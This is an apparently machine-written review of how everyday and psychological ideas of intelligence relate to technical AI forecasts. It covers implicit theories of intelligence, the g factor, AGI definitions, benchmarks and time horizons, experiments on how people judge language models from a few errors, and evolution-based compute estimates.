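# Everyday understanding of intelligence and technical models in AI forecasting

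## What do people mean by intelligence, and what do technical forecasts measure?

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments, companies and ordinary people all make such estimates, many of which depend on when a machine will be as intelligent as a person. Estimating that requires an idea of what intelligence is, as well as a measurement of how capable machines have become and how fast they are improving.

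People get their idea of intelligence mostly from everyday experience with quick and slow classmates, dogs, calculators and chatbots. From this experience they form a *lay model of intelligence*, the informal beliefs by which a person without technical training judges who or what is intelligent and what it will be able to do. Technical forecasts use *technical models*, which are explicit, usually numerical, and predict AI performance from measured inputs or past results. Neither kind of model is enough on its own to forecast when AI will be as intelligent as a person. Lay models don't include dates, and the dates technical models can give are for results such as test scores, so somebody still has to decide which score amounts to that level of intelligence.

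### What laypeople and psychologists count as intelligent

Psychologists call people's unwritten beliefs about intelligence "implicit theories." Sternberg (2000) points out in *The Concept of Intelligence* that parents use these beliefs to decide when a child is ready for a task, and interviewers use them to decide whom to hire.

In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), the American psychologist Robert Sternberg reported three experiments, which he and three co-authors published in a journal the following year. The team first asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of an intelligent or an unintelligent person. Specialists in intelligence research and a new group of laypeople then rated the behaviours. In the last experiment, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each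 one was.

Factor analysis, a method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, sorted the laypeople's ratings into three groups: practical problem-solving ability ("reasons logically and well"), verbal ability ("converses well") and social competence ("admits mistakes"). The specialists' ratings formed much the same groups, but with practical intelligence in place of social competence. The judgements of the fictitious people followed the same pattern, so the volunteers had not simply made up their lists for the occasion.

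Sternberg (1985) returned to the subject in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, asking professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to describe an ideally intelligent person in their own field, and residents of New Haven to describe an ideally intelligent person in general. People within each group agreed closely. Forty Yale students then took the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated most characteristic of intelligence and grouped those they expected to find together in the same person. Three dimensions captured 82% of the variation in the sorting. The strongest ran from problem-solving to verbal ability, and the weakest had mathematics, a high IQ and quick thinking at one end.

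The sorting task matters most for the discussion of machines. People put abilities in the same pile when they expect that someone who has one will probably have the others. The lay concept of intelligence therefore includes both a list of abilities and a belief that they tend to occur together in a person.

Sternberg tested how well this concept matches what intelligence tests measure. He had 30 adults describe themselves on the questionnaire, scored how closely each self-description resembled the laypeople's ideal, and compared those scores with results on a nonverbal intelligence test. The correlation was 0.48, which is respectable for a questionnaire, but the sample was very small and more than three quarters of the variation in test scores remained unaccounted for. He concluded that lay and scientific theories correspond substantially. He also observed that scientific theories grow partly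 out of scientists' own implicit theories, which weakens the conclusion somewhat. If the test designers began from the common picture of intelligence, agreement between lay and scientific theories is not independent evidence for either.

Laypeople and specialists seem to differ on whether knowledge is part of intelligence. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 young American adults, "What does being intelligent mean to you?" Almost half mentioned knowledge, and only 6% mentioned creativity. In the 1981 data, stored knowledge was not clearly part of the specialists' concept of intelligence, although applying knowledge to a problem was. The comparison is tentative because Coane and colleagues did not survey specialists. The difference matters more for judging machines than for judging people. People who know a great deal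 have usually had to learn and reason well to acquire that knowledge. A language model acquires wide knowledge from its training text, so anyone who treats knowledge as the mark of intelligence will rate it highly for that alone.

### A different list in Kenya

American psychologists and shoppers may agree about intelligence because they share a culture. In *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001) describe a Luo-speaking village in rural Kenya where four words together cover what English speakers mean by "intelligence". *Rieko* covers knowledge, skill and competence. *Luoro* covers respect, care for others, diligence and readiness to share. *Paro* means thinking a problem through, including on other people's behalf, and *winjo* means understanding what someone has said or what is going on.

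*Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (Oppong, 2020) repeats an example from the study. A boy wakes to find no food in the house for the coming days. He cuts wood, burns charcoal, sells it in town at a good profit and takes all the money home to his grandmother. Noticing the problem shows *paro*, working out what to do shows *winjo*, doing it for the family shows *luoro*, and succeeding shows *rieko*. By this account, he would have been less intelligent if he had kept the money, even though he would have been just as good at the charcoal trade.

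The researchers also had classmates, teachers and other adults rate 86 children on the four qualities. The ratings fell into two clusters, one cognitive and one social and emotional. Only the cognitive cluster and, among the individual qualities, *rieko* correlated with Western ability tests and with school marks in English and mathematics. So the tests captured only part of what the villagers meant by intelligence. American laypeople had also listed social competence, so the contrast with the United States is partly in how much weight people give it.

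In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) concludes from such studies that calling someone intelligent means saying they are better than most people at solving intellectual problems that the speaker considers worth solving. If he is right, "as intelligent as a person" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which problems count and which people set the standard. Many intelligence researchers would disagree. Based on a statistical finding, they argue that intelligence is one objective quantity that doesn't depend on what a culture values.

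### The positive manifold and *g*

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' standing in several school subjects, and in a test of telling musical pitches apart, at a small preparatory school. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rank the pupils in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 that the measures have no linear relation. These are some of his figures:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
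|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | | | | |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1 |
| *Loading on g* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* | *0.67* |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Pupils who did well in classics tended to do well in mathematics and even at hearing pitch. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many tests and call it the *positive manifold*. The *general factor*, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation. The bottom row gives each measure's loading, which is how strongly it reflects *g*. If *g* were the only thing two measures had in common, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings. For English and pitch, the product is 0.80 × 0.67, or 0.54, which matches the table.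 For mathematics and pitch, it is 0.50, close to the observed 0.45.

Curry notes that *g* predicts job performance better than any other psychological measure, except possibly conscientiousness. But researchers still disagree about what produces it. Some attribute it to mental speed, others to working memory or the efficiency of particular brain networks. Coane and colleagues add that many tests draw on skills that Western schools teach, which would by itself raise the correlations between scores.

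The correlations between mental abilities depend heavily on which abilities researchers test, as a study in the Kenyan village of Usenge shows. Sternberg and Grigorenko tested children there on the herbal medicines they use to treat themselves and others. Curry reports that skill with the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning and correlated negatively with English vocabulary. Families in the village valued the remedies and had limited use for formal schooling, so children put their effort into one or the other.

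The finding also concerns differences between people. We can't infer from it that a machine with excellent English will be good at mathematics, because nobody has shown that whatever links the two abilities in pupils is present in the machine. Whether the abilities of AI systems are correlated is a separate empirical question.

### Two definitions that leave humans out

Computer scientists who wanted to compare machines with each other needed a definition that did not begin from people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gathered dozens of existing definitions and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

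Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is one of the environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. The agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments.

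The definition is exact, but nobody can compute it, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Program length also depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfavorable choice of language can give a good agent a low score. The definition's use is conceptual. It rewards breadth, so a chess program that can do nothing else scores close to zero.

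François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring achievement at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a developer can buy skill at any given task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice, and that the result reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its weighting terms his measure is an average, over a range of tasks, of

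difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs learn to play an unfamiliar game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter would see a smaller gap. Under their formula, the slow learner loses some reward while it practises, but a program's score isn't reduced for knowledge its designers built in.

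Which of the two definitions suits a forecaster depends on the question. For predicting when machines will do a certain job, achievement is what matters, however the machines came by it. A forecaster who wants to know whether machines will handle jobs that nobody prepared them for has reason to prefer Chollet's definition.

### What would count as AGI

Forecasters usually replace "as intelligent as a person" with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. This is an improvement, but it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how many tasks count as "most". Forecasters have to decide these things themselves, and they decide differently.

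Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, runs two long-standing questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one concerns a single "weakly general" system, which must pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), resolve ambiguous pronouns that call for common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play an old video game from its screen images. The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, strong results on academic and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

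A system that talks, sees and reasons superbly but cannot control a robot could meet every condition of the first question, but it would fail the second because it could not assemble the model car. OpenAI's 2018 charter offers a third standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether the same system meets that standard depends on how much of the world's paid work is physical. Two forecasters using different standards may therefore give AGI dates ten years apart while agreeing entirely about what machines will be able to do in each of those years.

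### The raw materials of technical forecasts

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. A standard estimate for a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Analysts like this quantity because they can often estimate it from outside a company and project it from spending on chips. But computation is an input, and to predict performance from it they need a scaling law, a fitted equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computation.

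A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, so random guessing scores about 25%. Benchmarks measure output directly and let anyone compare this year's systems with last year's. However, a gain from 50% to 60% may not represent the same progress as a gain from 85% to 95%, and once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Some forecasters therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index that gives each model one score.

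Time horizons put AI performance on a scale that a layperson can picture. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run an AI system on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time the people needed. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may well finish them in minutes.

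None of these quantities is intelligence as the New Haven residents, the Luo villagers, Legg and Hutter, or Chollet understand it. A forecaster who projects a time horizon of one month for some future year needs a *bridging assumption* to turn that projection into a forecast of AGI. A bridging assumption is a claim that connects the measured quantity to the outcome, for instance that a system able to complete month-long software projects could also do most other office work. The trend data cannot establish that claim, so people argue for or against it using their general ideas of what intelligence is and which abilities occur together.

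### Two kinds of knowledge in the same head

Evidence suggests that experts use the lay model of intelligence too. Sternberg attributes implicit theories to both psychologists and laypeople, and Curry cites studies in which intelligence researchers attribute intelligence in much the same way, and for the same purposes, as everyone else. There is little reason to expect machine-learning engineers to be different. An engineer who knows the scaling literature may still judge a new model by trying a few favourite puzzles, and if it fails one that a child could solve, she may think less of its abilities in general. That inference comes from her experience of people, and nothing in her training in machine learning supports it. Laypeople can also use technical models. For example, a retired teacher who plots benchmark scores against release dates and extends the line with a ruler is using a crude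 one.

Everyday ideas of intelligence also influence the technical measurements. The choice of MMLU's 57 subjects reflects a schoolroom idea of what an intelligent person knows. Half of the young Americans had a similar idea when they defined intelligence by knowledge. People designing a benchmark in Usenge might have included herbal medicine.

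## How do people judge what a person or machine can do from a few examples?

An employer usually sees an hour or two of a candidate's work before deciding what the candidate could do in a year. The employer infers the rest from a sense of which tasks are hard and from the belief, seen in Sternberg's sorting task, that certain abilities occur together. People do the same with machines. Someone who watches a chatbot write a good cover letter and then miscount the letters in a word forms an opinion of the chatbot in general from those two results.

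Judging ability from a few examples works well when the subject is a person. How well it works for a machine depends largely on whether the things that are hard for people are also hard for the machine.

### The ability model

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) formalizes this reasoning as an *ability model*. Within a domain, such as mathematics, each agent (a person or a machine) has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. More ability never lowers the chance of success on a task, and more difficulty never raises it.

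A further assumption is that as tasks get harder, strong and weak agents both succeed less often, but the weak agent's success rate falls by a larger proportion. Success on a hard task is therefore the best evidence that an agent is strong, and failure on an easy task is the best evidence that it is weak, because strong agents hardly ever fail easy tasks. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, and the standard models for scoring school tests also have it.

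Suppose an observer knows that an agent is either strong or weak and thinks the two equally likely. A strong agent passes easy tasks 98% of the time and hard tasks 40% of the time. A weak agent passes 70% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. The observer now sees the agent fail an easy task. Strong agents do this 2% of the time and weak agents 30% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this agent is strong is

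2 ÷ (2 + 30) = 6%

If the agent had instead failed a hard task, the result would be 60 ÷ (60 + 95), or 39%. The observer would learn little from this failure, because even strong agents fail most hard tasks. An interviewer who asks an accountant to define a debit learns almost nothing from a correct answer but a great deal from a wrong one.

The observer then uses the new estimate to predict how the agent will do on other tasks. Before seeing any results, she would have given the agent a 22.5% chance on a hard task, halfway between 40% and 5%. After a hard failure she would give it about 19%, and after an easy failure only 7%. Under the ability model, one failure on an easy task therefore leads her to expect failure on nearly all hard tasks.

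### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

To use the model, an observer has to know how difficult each task is for the agent. With other people, her own experience is a fair guide. With an AI system she has no such experience, and may assume that what is hard for people is hard for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection* and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

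The weight λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). An observer who has only a vague idea of which tasks are hard for a machine can reasonably project at first, starting from what she knows about people and adjusting as she learns more. But she will misjudge the machine if she adjusts too little.

To see how this can mislead people, suppose that a strong system passes 85% of tasks and a weak one 60%, regardless of how hard people find them. If the system is equally likely to be strong or weak at the start, a failure on any task lowers the chance that it is strong to 15 ÷ (15 + 40), or 27%. The table compares the two cases, both starting from 50%.

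| What the observer sees | Chance of "strong" if human difficulty matters | Chance of "strong" if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 6% | 27% |
| Fails a hard task | 39% | 27% |
| Passes an easy task | 58% | 59% |
| Passes a hard task | 89% | 59% |

An observer who projects when she shouldn't judges too harshly after seeing a failure on an easy task and too leniently after a failure on a hard one. Her largest error, 30 percentage points, comes after a success on a hard task. After a success on an easy task, her estimate is almost exactly right, although the reasoning behind it is wrong.

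### A test with 414 school mathematics problems

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty differed for humans and machines. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, and gave them to adults recruited through a website that supplies paid research participants. They measured each question's difficulty for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. They also gave every question to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with about two thirds for the adults. But it missed roughly one question in five at every level of human difficulty, including questions that nearly all the adults got right.

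The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 people to do the same for a randomly chosen human test-taker. Participants tried each question themselves first and earned more for accurate estimates. They gave the human test-taker about an 85% chance on the easiest questions and 30% on the hardest, and gave ChatGPT about 90% and 65%. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

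People seem to have judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a very good mathematics student. As problems got harder, participants' estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as their estimates for people. To check whether this meant that participants projected only weakly, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who had the highest opinion of the human test-taker. Those participants' estimates for the human fell almost exactly as the estimates for ChatGPT did.

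In the next part of the experiment, each participant estimated the agent's chance of answering one hard question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right or wrong, and then revised the estimate. The revisions followed the ability model. When ChatGPT got the other question right, participants raised their estimates by about 8 percentage points more if that question was 50 points harder for people. When ChatGPT got it wrong, they lowered their estimates by about 4 points more if it was 50 points easier.

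Failures on easy questions therefore had a modest effect, smaller than that of successes on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may also have reasoned directly from one task to a similar one. Participants only had to predict performance on hard questions, so a success on another hard question was both a sign of ability and a similar case. A failure on an easy question was a strong sign of low ability but came from a less similar question.

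### How far one result travels

The ability model applies within a domain, and people have to decide where a domain ends. If they think art history and arithmetic depend on the same ability, a mistake in one will lower their expectations in the other.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 workers on an online job marketplace 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, whom the researchers described as either another person or an AI system. Two thirds of the workers then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen language models whose accuracy in each topic was close to that of the human partners.

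Workers who saw no scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw scores corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly afterwards. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate human partners.

Kelly and colleagues then compared two statistical models of the workers' estimates, one in which a partner had a single ability and one in which it had a separate ability for each topic. The second fitted better for both human and AI partners, so the workers did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the four abilities to be much more closely correlated in an AI system than in a person, and they still did so after repeated rounds of scores. After the first round with a less accurate AI partner, they lowered their estimates in all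 four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

The researchers matched accuracy topic by topic, using different models for different topics, so the "AI system" was several systems under one label. The experiment therefore measures what people expect of a machine and how slowly they revise those expectations, but it doesn't measure how closely the abilities of a real AI system are correlated.

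Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference one question at a time. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw the model's answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the latter a set chosen to be difficult for language models.

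For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that probably would change minds, and concentrated the survey on those. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's generalisations were therefore regular enough to predict from the wording of the questions.

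BERT's predictions also showed that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A right answer to a basic question about colour didn't change people's opinion of how well the model being judged knew chemistry, but a wrong answer made them more likely to change it. A right answer about a television comedy didn't change how well they expected the model to do in arithmetic. These results fit the ability model, as long as people see chemistry and colour as more closely related than comedy and arithmetic.

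Vafa and colleagues' finding that people seem reluctant to generalise is compatible with Kelly and colleagues' finding that they seem too ready to. A single answer is weak evidence about an unrelated subject, and people are right to ignore it. The workers in the trivia experiment saw a partner's scores on whole sets of questions, which gave them much more reason to form a general opinion.

### Why a more capable model can match expectations worse

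When people judge a system from examples, a better system may surprise them more. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first correctly answers every arithmetic question and nothing else. The second also correctly answers every question in multivariable calculus, but none in single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is therefore at least as good on every question. A user who tries the first model sees that it can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and never gets a wrong answer. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable calculus problems trusts it with all of mathematics, and gets wrong answers whenever a problem needs single-variable calculus.

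To see whether real models behave like this, the team scored eight of them against human expectations, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. For each question the score was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is people's estimate of the chance that it would, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever a correct answer seemed more likely than not. A value of 99 suits someone who would insist on being 99% sure. The researchers divided the total by the sum of the weights, so that scores ran from 0 to 1. These are the results for five of the models:

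| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched expectations best for the relaxed user and worst for the cautious one. This is probably because people trust a model more when it answers more of the sample questions correctly, and they extend some of that trust to questions it can't answer.

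The scores in the last column are very close, so the reversal is easy to overstate. With α at 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt that the model would get those questions right. A score near 0.38 means that people gave GPT-4 slightly better than a 60% chance on the questions it failed. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, that chance was only a point or two lower. Because the score is divided by the weights, GPT-4 also gets almost no credit in that column for failing fewer questions. The result is therefore no reason to prefer Alpaca for cautious work, but it does suggest that making a model more capable doesn't automatically make its remaining mistakes easier to foresee.

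Some of those mistakes occur on tasks very similar to ones the system gets right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a small change in wording, length or format can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. A system may therefore be very accurate on average and still leave its users unsure which answers to trust. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem called "potemkin understanding", in which a model may define a metaphor correctly but do badly at identifying metaphors in a text. In a person, a correct definition would be good evidence of the ability to identify metaphors.

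Overconfidence of this kind could in theory cancel the benefit of a better system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who shares projects with an AI system and decides how much effort to put into each one. If the worker overestimates the system, a larger system can lead to worse joint results over a certain range, because the worker withdraws effort faster than the system improves. The model shows that this effect is possible, but not how common it is.

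### Machines that look and talk like people

Dreyfuss and Raux give two reasons why people project. Predicting an unfamiliar technology is hard, so people fall back on the predictions they would make about each other. Developers also give AI systems human features, which encourages the comparison. The researchers tested whether reducing anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human, would improve people's decisions.

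They sorted school mathematics problems into an easy set, on which people scored 78%, and a hard set, on which people scored 23%. The AI scored 66% on both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether each answer was correct. They then decided who should handle ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would average 13.2.

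For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw a "black box", described in the instructions in impersonal language. In the Morgan group, 34% gave every problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who chose the best split was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

In the researchers' theory, a person who projects fully can never settle on the split, because once the AI does better on hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability and must be better at easy ones too. More than half of the Morgan group chose the split anyway, so a run of direct comparisons seems to help many people overcome the mistake. The evidence that a plainer presentation improves decisions is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the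 share who gave everything to the AI fell in the same way, but the share who chose the best split did not rise. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of these people hadn't realised which set was harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

They found a similar reaction outside mathematics, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey picks the closest match from a library of human-checked answers, so when it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. One group saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given by mistake, while the other saw equally useless but stranger ones. For instance, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain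 where in the car to install one or, more strangely, recommend a brand of baby food.

The stranger mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones, and their trust by 75% more. When the researchers offered parents a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used it. That is about 6 people and 15 people, so the difference in use is based on very few people. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so differences in its accuracy cannot explain their different judgments.

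Anthropomorphism can also make people overrate machines. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that it leads researchers to mistake ordinary statistical patterns for signs of AGI. Their main example is a 2023 study that found the geographical coordinates of places encoded inside a language model. Many readers took this as proof that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues fed noisy coordinates, mixed with many random numbers, into a small untrained neural network and recovered a rough world map from it using a similar method. This shows that finding a map inside a system is weak evidence of general intelligence. It doesn't prove that language models lack such maps, because the small network received the coordinates directly, whereas a language model has to work them out from text.

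### Newer systems and more experienced users

The language models that answered the trivia, school mathematics and benchmark questions in these experiments all date from 2023 or earlier. Their age limits the conclusions about machines more than those about people. GPT-3.5's mistakes were spread evenly across problems that people find easy and hard, but that result comes from one model on one set of problems, and Dreyfuss and Raux warn against generalising from it. If a model answered every school problem correctly, there would be no mistakes to predict from how hard people find the problems.

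Human difficulty does predict what newer models can do on some tasks. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments, and had human experts rate the difficulty of each prediction. The models were less accurate on the questions that the experts rated harder, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. On such tasks, an observer who projects human difficulty onto models will do better than one who ignores it. Projection is a mistake only on tasks where difficulty for people and difficulty for models differ, and a forecaster often won't know in advance which tasks those are.

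In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off using a tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. They had planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors in simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors in complex ones, which was not a significant difference.

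The result counts against a strong version of the projection story, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so an easy error could have lowered bids by as much as two extra errors did without the experiment reliably detecting it. The range of difficulty was also narrow. A "hard" task was a diagram with a few more boxes, whereas 92% of adults had failed the hardest TIMSS question. And in a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants did lower their ratings slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones.

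Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange failures as long as they can see the pattern. People aren't confused, for example, when a calculator that is superhuman at arithmetic can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, the errors all fell at one end of the range, and participants saw a summary before they bid. Both features made the errors much easier to learn from than the scattered mistakes of a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

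Evidence on whether experience with AI improves these judgements is mixed. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found hints that errors on easy tasks put off mainly people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose for themselves than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals' predictions leaned towards their own choices. Participants with more experience of generative AI did not appear to predict any better. The experiment concerned preferences, which have no right answer, so it is only indirect evidence about judgements of ability.

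Professionals can misjudge AI in their own field. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers a 2023 experiment in which 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the quality of their work by about 40% on tasks within its abilities, but on a task beyond them, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. Qi and Wang cite a later trial by METR in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, and afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time. They were partly misjudging their own working speed rather than what the tools could do, but the result is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions, even experts', as a measure of capability.

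### Reading about one striking success or failure

News about AI favours failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones, because those results surprise people. These results also lead to the largest errors when a reader wrongly assumes that tasks are as hard for AI as they are for people. Suppose a forecaster reads that a leading model has failed a puzzle any child could solve. If she is unsure whether human difficulty matters for this kind of puzzle and gives equal weight to the two assumptions in the earlier table, the failure lowers her estimate that the system is strong from 50% to about 20%. Under the ability model alone, her estimate would fall to 6%.

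She should also ask how many puzzles people tried before the system failed one. If users test a system on 200 easy tasks and publicise any failure, even a strong agent that passes each task 98% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once, assuming the results are independent. A weak agent will almost certainly fail at least once too, so news of a failure leaves her estimate at about 50%, where it began. Similarly, if a developer tries 50 hard tasks and announces the best result, a weak agent with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. She would learn far more from the success rate on a set of tasks chosen before anyone saw the results.

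A single failure can still matter to someone who needs the system for that task. A hospital that learns a model misreads one common abbreviation has good reason to worry about its records, however capable the model is overall.

Misjudging what a system can do now is also a different error from misjudging how fast systems will improve. Participants in these experiments judged existing systems and did not predict what the next generation would do. Dreyfuss and Raux consider technology that improves over time only in a theoretical extension, where people who project start using AI too late and then use it for too much, including tasks that humans still do better. This is a prediction about adoption, and they did not test it.

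Misjudging today's systems and misjudging the rate of progress affect a forecast differently. Suppose AI is four years from some milestone at its true rate of progress. A forecaster who gets the rate right but underrates today's systems by one year's worth of progress will predict five years. A forecaster who judges today's systems correctly but thinks progress is at half its true rate will predict eight years.

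## What can comparisons with animals and human brains tell a forecaster?

AI forecasters have few precedents. Animals and humans are the only clear examples of flexible intelligence outside computing, so forecasters have drawn conclusions about machines from how brains became intelligent and how much minds differ.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that brains similarly show that intelligent machines are possible. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that since evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably do the same, and so will probably build human-level AI before long.

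The existence of brains is good evidence that a physical system can be intelligent, but nothing in biology supports the claim that engineers will build one before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the problem may have been manageable for evolution, but engineers will solve it soon only if they are good at such problems, and the evidence for that has to come from outside biology.

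One way to get a date would be to ask when computers could repeat evolution's work. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that all the animals alive at any one time, from insects to mammals, have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year means running it a billion times faster:

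10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulation was. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, closing the gap would take 100 to 190 years.

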